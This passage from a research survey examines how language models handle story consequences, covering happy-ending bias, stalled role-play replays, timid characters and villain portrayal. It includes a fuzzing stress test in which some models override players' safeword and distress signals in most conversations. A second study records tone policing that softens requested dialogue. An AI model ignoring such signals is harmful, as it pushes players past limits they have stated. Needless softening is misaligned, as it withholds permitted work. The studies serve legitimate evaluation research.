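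Small errors in the odds also compound over many turns. If a player has agreed to a 10% risk of death on each dangerous turn, the thief should die within 20 such turns in about 88% of stories. If the narrator sets the risk at 5% instead, she dies in about 64%. The difference on each turn is 5 percentage points, which a short test could easily miss.

Yu and colleagues report that models often struggled to apply a game's rules consistently, especially in long or complex scenarios. The researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier and stopped their main simulations after ten rounds to limit the cost. Their result concerns rules rather than the severity of consequences, but a narrator that loses track of a character's health will probably lose track of her injuries too.

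Fixed player turns stop working in a long story, since "I climb the wall" makes no sense once the thief is dead. Testers can instead use the same simulated player for every model, with written instructions about how much risk the player should take. They can also start the model at turn 20 with a human-written history and compare its next reply with the one it gives after 20 turns of its own narration. If the reply is accurate after the human-written history but too mild after the model's own, the cause is accumulated errors, not the length of the story.

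Character deaths can skew averages for later turns. A harsh narrator kills many characters early, so the stories that reach turn 20 are the ones in which it happened to be gentle. Its late replies may therefore look milder than those of a narrator that rarely kills anyone. Testers should score whole playthroughs, including those that ended early, and calculate confidence intervals by treating each starting scenario, rather than each turn, as one observation.

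## What experiments show about mercy, harshness and flatness

Early experiments mainly tested whether language models write too many happy endings, and found that they do. Newer experiments have also found stories that stall before the end, villains who bluster when they should scheme, and models that continue a frightening scene after the player asks them to stop.

### Happy endings by default

For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), Tian, Huang and colleagues collected 819 plot synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia. They left out famous films and changed the names in the rest so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on memory. They gave GPT-4 each film's altered title, opening situation and genre, and had it write its own synopsis. Trained annotators assigned 440 of the human and GPT-4 synopses to one of seven story arcs, which describe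 how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

Two arcs with bad endings were fairly common in the human stories and nearly absent from GPT-4's. A gradual fall made up 14.6% of the human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's. A fall followed by a recovery and a final fall made up 9.3% of the human stories and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Steady rises to success were more common in GPT-4's stories (13.0%) than in the human ones (4.4%). More than half of GPT-4's stories followed the arc that human writers also used most, in which somebody gets into trouble and then gets out of it. The major setback and the climax came earlier in GPT-4's stories than in the human ones, and GPT-4 often resolved them quickly.

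Story arcs are better evidence about consequences than mood is, because they follow what happens to the main character. But they show only the direction of the change, not its size, so a thief who is fined and one who is hanged both have falling arcs. Tian and colleagues also report the shares for all genres together, so the totals could look much the same if GPT-4 had ended a few comedies in disaster and nearly every tragedy in triumph.

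*Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games*, an earlier study by Taveekitworachai, Gursesli and colleagues, suggests that the happy endings were a default and not an inability to write anything else. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, for 100 short stories for a fantasy action game without mentioning how they should end, and all 100 ended happily. When they requested 100 stories with negative endings, all 100 had one. When they requested 100 with neutral endings, 81 counted as neutral and 19 as positive.

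A happy ending is a reasonable guess when nobody has asked for anything else, so the first result isn't clearly an error. The 19 stories that were supposed to end neutrally but counted as positive are better evidence of a bias toward happy endings, since ChatGPT had been explicitly asked for neutral endings and these stories all missed in the same direction. But ChatGPT classified its own stories, and it may have misread some neutral endings as happy ones. The label "negative" also covers everything from a lost treasure to a massacre, so the perfect score for negative endings doesn't show that the model could write an ending of a particular severity. The researchers leave open whether models should stop favoring happy endings, because a sad ending may upset some users.

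Nonaka and Perry's *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) adds newer evidence about how much stories vary. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write about 250 science-fiction stories each, and compared these with 168 human stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older, out-of-copyright books. Their software linked two characters whenever both appeared in the same short passage. A classifier then rated the passages each pair shared, and the link got a value of 1 if those passages were positive overall and −1 if they were negative.

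The average link was −0.06 in the human stories and between 0.24 and 0.66 in the models' stories. This means about 47% of the links in a typical human story were positive, compared with 62% to 83% in the models'. The average link also varied less from story to story for the models, with a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.25 for each model, compared with 0.40 for the human writers.

This is what flattening would look like, but the comparison made it likely from the start. Each model wrote all its stories from one template, while the human stories came from many writers. A single human author who wrote 250 stories from the same template might also have varied less. The links also reflect the mood of a passage, not what its characters lose. Two friends dying in battle and two friends complaining about the weather would probably both get a negative link.

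### Replaying forty stories

In a more recent paper, *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models act out the characters in a story instead of writing the whole story. They took 20 English short stories from magazines and 20 unpublished scripts for Chinese short dramas, cut each one off between 50% and 70% of the way through, and kept the rest for comparison. From the first part, a model wrote a persona for each main character, covering personality, relationships, memories, secrets and goals.

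One model, the actor, then played all the main characters and continued the story from the cut. The researchers used six actors: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. Each replayed every story once, for a total of 240 replays. In all of them, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of a game master's work. It chose who acted next, decided the result of each action and played the minor characters. A replay ended when the characters had settled the central conflict or all their goals, when two rounds in a row brought nothing new, or when it reached the round limit.

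At five points in each replay and each original, a judge model scored the story from 1 to 7 on four qualities: mood (from dark to bright), intensity of the plot, progress toward settling the central conflict, and warmth between characters. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the original's scores from the replay's and averaged the differences for each actor and quality, which gave 24 results. All 24 were negative, and 23 were statistically significant. On average, the replays were darker, less intense, less resolved and colder than the originals.

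Darker and colder stories are the opposite of what the earlier studies found. The explanation lies mostly in the Chinese scripts, which tend to end warmly. The differences at the last of the five points, given here as the range over the six actors, show how much the two kinds of story diverged:

| Quality at the end | English short stories | Chinese scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.8 to −1.1 | −2.7 to −3.4 |
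| Warmth between characters | −0.7 to −1.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Plot intensity | −0.8 to −2.1 | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| Progress toward settling the conflict | −1.6 to −2.7 | −3.1 to −3.7 |

By the end of a typical script, the family has made peace and little is happening. The replays stopped while people were still quarreling, so they scored lower for mood and warmth but higher for intensity. The replay's mood was darker than the original's in only 10 to 14 of the 20 English stories, depending on the actor. All the scripts were in Chinese and all the short stories in English, so nobody can tell whether the form or the language made the difference.

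The clearest result is that few replays resolved their stories. The central conflict was settled, or nearly so, in 39 of the 40 originals. Of the 240 replays, 7 ended with a character achieving a goal and 13 with some other resolution. Another 118 came to a standstill, and the remaining 102 ran out of rounds or time with the story still moving. In one script, a man offers a secretary a deal that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later they are engaged. In the replays, none of the six actors had her accept or refuse.

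### Softening, flattening or stalling

A model that softens stories should make them brighter and warmer, but these replays became less so. The secretary received no outcome at all, so she wasn't treated leniently either.

Flattening fits some of the results. The standard deviation of mood across the 40 originals grew from 0.94 at the first point to 2.11 at the last, as some stories ended happily and others badly. Across the replays, it was between 0.72 and 1.11 at the last point. If the author's version is the target, the replays' final moods varied about half as much as they should have, or less. A replay's final mood partly followed the original's, with a rank correlation between 0.27 and 0.48 depending on the actor. For the other three qualities, the correlation was close to zero. In a severity test, a slope well below 1 would reveal this kind of failure.

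But the replays' final spread was close to the originals' spread at the first point. The actors mostly failed to move the stories apart, rather than pushing them together. Progress toward settling the conflict shows this more clearly. The originals became more alike on that quality (their standard deviation fell from 1.48 to 0.63) because nearly all of them reached a resolution, while the replays became more varied. A general tendency to make stories alike would have reduced the replays' spread on both qualities. "Stalling" therefore describes the pattern better than "softening" or "flattening".

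Some of the stalling may come from the setup. The researchers told each actor that hesitating, waiting and backing down were all acceptable if they suited the character, and added "Never add drama for its own sake." They didn't try other wording. They had no second human continuation of any story, so part of the gap could be the difference between any two writers. Personas didn't cause the stalling. When GPT-5.5 replayed all 40 stories without them, 27 came to a standstill, none ended with a goal achieved, and the plots were even quieter and less resolved.

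The results may also differ from those of the earlier studies because the models controlled different amounts of the story. GPT-4 wrote whole synopses, so it could add a lucky discovery or a change of heart whenever the hero needed one. An actor in a replay could decide only what its characters said and did, so it couldn't bring about a happy ending by itself. The replays didn't reach unhappy endings either, because every character was waiting for someone else to give way.

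The main limitation for consequence severity is that the actor only plays a character, while GPT-5.6 Sol decides what happens as a result. If the thief from the rooftops appeared in one of these replays, the actor would decide whether she jumps, and GPT-5.6 Sol would decide whether she breaks her leg. Zhang and colleagues never replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with another model, so the experiment can't show whether any of the six actors would be merciful or harsh as a narrator.

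### How far characters will go

Zhang and colleagues also examined single decisions, using five labels for how hard a character pushes. From weakest to strongest, the labels are yield, hold (wait or avoid acting), press (pursue a goal by ordinary means), oppose, and cross (use force, threats, theft or deception, or break a rule).

For each decision, a judge read the persona and the situation, but not the character's action, and chose the label that the persona called for. The judge then labeled the actual action and a second action that the same model had produced at the same point without the persona. In one story, the lady of a manor orders two visitors into separate rooms. One of them, Caspar, has a persona that puts loyalty first and calls for him to oppose her, and he refuses to leave his companion. Without the persona, the model had him head for his room as told while looking for exits,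 which the judge labeled "press".

The analysis covers 2,824 decisions. Without the persona, the models acted less strongly than the persona called for about one time in six and more strongly about one time in ten, so they leaned toward caution, though errors in the other direction were not rare. With the persona, they still fell short in 20% of the decisions where it called for crossing a line. GPT-5.5 fell short in 36% of these decisions, and the other five models in 13% to 21%.

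The figure of 20% needs care, because "cross" is the top of the scale. A character whose persona calls for crossing can miss only by doing too little, just as one whose persona calls for yielding can miss only by doing too much. The full results, with the share of stronger actions worked out from the other two, look quite different:

| Persona's call | Share of decisions | Weaker action | Action as called | Stronger action |
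|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 3% | 86% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 8% | 85% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Characters followed a call to cross a line more reliably than a call to yield or wait. Weighted by how common each call was, about 7% of all actions were weaker than the persona called for and about 10% were stronger. Given personas, the models therefore overshot slightly more often than they fell short, although the bottom row alone would suggest that they were simply timid.

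These totals don't show how large each miss was, and some of the timid misses were large. When GPT-5.5 didn't follow a call to cross a line, the character dropped two steps to "press" about as often as one step to "oppose". Judging errors could also produce part of the pattern, as they can at the ends of the severity scale. The judge agreed with people about what a persona called for at a level of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with each other no better (0.51).

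Comparing the same calls with and without the persona is safer, because the judge's errors in reading the persona affect both sides. Models followed 66% of the calls to cross a line when they lacked the persona and 80% when they had it. A written persona can make a character bolder, but it doesn't always. The persona of Isolde Varne, the lady of the manor, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When the researchers interviewed the character during Claude Sonnet 5's replay, she affirmed this every time and got full marks. But at a decision where her persona called for force, she backed down, and so did the model without the persona.

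Caution of this kind could reduce the harm in a story even when the narrator doesn't soften any consequence. If the narrator voices guards who are too timid to draw their swords, there will be fewer wounds to describe. Timid heroes have a similar effect, since a thief who avoids jumping won't get hurt in a fall.

### Villains who bluster

A model's caution should weaken its portrayal of villains most, because villains harm people. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. It has 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The model receives the character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor.

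A judge model then looks for places where the performance doesn't fit the character and deducts between 1 and 5 points for each. The final score is

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the total of the deductions, *D*ₘ is the largest single one, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to slip in a long scene. A character who speaks four times and loses 3 points for one slip and 1 for another scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

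The models, which date from 2025, averaged 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than cruelty. GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96, and a model's rank as a general chatbot poorly predicted how well it played them.

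These scores don't prove that models make villains too nice, because the formula takes points from a villain who is violent in the wrong way as well as from one who is too kind. Yi and colleagues report that models often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression. For example, a courtier who is supposed to ruin the thief with a forged letter might instead scream that he'll have her head. He would sound more dangerous than the character should, but leave her reputation intact.

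Moral RolePlay rates only how the villain behaves, not what happens to the other characters, so it can't show whether the models' villains do too little or too much harm.

### A villain with limits on both sides

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a two-sided test, although it includes only one villain. It adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding a program many varied inputs to find the ones that break it. Here the program is a model with a role and a list of rules, and the inputs are conversations with simulated users. One of the five roles is Lord Malachar the Undying, a lich-king (an undead sorcerer king) in a dark fantasy game.

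Malachar has four rules. He must stay menacing, so befriending the players or agreeing to an alliance is a clear breach. He must stay in character. He must respect safety signals, which include the safeword "lantern" and players' statements that they are under 18, uncomfortable or in distress. He must also keep the intensity of his menace suited to the genre, a rule that forbids explicit descriptions of gore, torture or sexual violence, as well as hatred modeled on real prejudice.

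The menace rule sets a lower limit on how threatening Malachar can be, and the intensity rule sets an upper one. Together they work somewhat like a tolerance band, and a safety signal lowers the upper limit during play. Ghate and colleagues ran 240 conversations with each of three models, with up to eight turns in each. A judge model graded every reply against every rule, and the worst reply determined the result for the whole conversation. These are the shares of conversations with a clear breach:

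| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay menacing | 0.5% | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Stay in character | 4.0% | 19.7% | 73.0% |
| Respect safety signals | 58.0% | 62.4% | 3.8% |
| Keep the intensity suitable | 19.0% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

Given the same rules, the models failed in opposite ways. Qwen and Gemma, which anyone can download, overrode players' safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did, but it broke character in 73%. Qwen would have looked like the best narrator of the three if the test had measured only menace, and Claude would have come out far ahead if it had measured only safety.

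When partial lapses are counted along with full ones, the same model can be both too lenient and too harsh. By this count, Gemma fell short on menace in 40% of conversations and exceeded the intensity limit in 65%. The figures were 17% and 60% for Qwen, and 73% and 27% for Claude.

Some of Claude's breaches may have been right. They were concentrated where players tried to pause the scene or step outside the game, and a player who is really distressed may need a reply that isn't in a lich-king's voice. But the judge graded each rule separately, and the rule about staying in character forbids any mention of safety rules. A model that eased off after "lantern" could also have lost points on menace. The published rates don't show how often either happened.

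The rates are also too high to describe ordinary play. The software searched for failures, and once a scenario had made a model break a rule, it wrote variations on that scenario and tried again. The 58% is therefore a sign of a real weakness, but not an estimate of how often players who say "lantern" get ignored. People agreed with the judge on 86% of the ratings of clear breaches for this role. None of the three models was among the most capable of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

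The limits apply to Malachar's manner, not to the severity of what happens. He could satisfy both by making dark hints for eight turns while the thief walks out unharmed, or by having her killed behind a closed door, and those outcomes are at opposite ends of the 0-to-6 scale. The intensity rule also covers only one genre. A fair test would put a similar character in a bedtime story, where a villain who stayed as menacing as the lower limit requires would be a mistake.

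The results for safety signals are more relevant, since a model that continues with equally intense material after a signal has exceeded the player's limit. These results are some of the best published evidence that role-play models can be too harsh as well as too mild, although they measure how intense a scene is rather than what a character loses.

### One topic in four literary forms

Only one of these experiments kept the topic the same while changing the kind of story, and it was very small. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) combined four literary forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with six topics, from a serial killer to making breakfast. They discussed each of the 24 combinations with Gemini 3 Flash and looked for five unwanted behaviors, including tone policing, in which the model softens strong emotion or discourages a negative tone.

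The researchers found tone policing in 5 of the 24 conversations. It appeared in three of the six folktales, but in no more than one of the six conversations for any other form. The researchers suggest that the model may associate folktales with traditional language, but the pattern could also be due to chance. If five cases fell at random among the 24 conversations, at least three would be in the folktales about 8% of the time. The researchers also compared five habits across four forms, which made it more likely that at least one striking difference would appear by chance.

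The three researchers agreed on tone policing more than on any of the other habits (0.63, where 1 is perfect), so it was fairly easy to recognize. But they tried to provoke it by asking the model to rewrite a character's dialogue as slang or internet lingo, which is very different from testing severity. A model that refuses to let a folktale fox talk like a teenager might still let the hounds catch it, and the researchers didn't test that.
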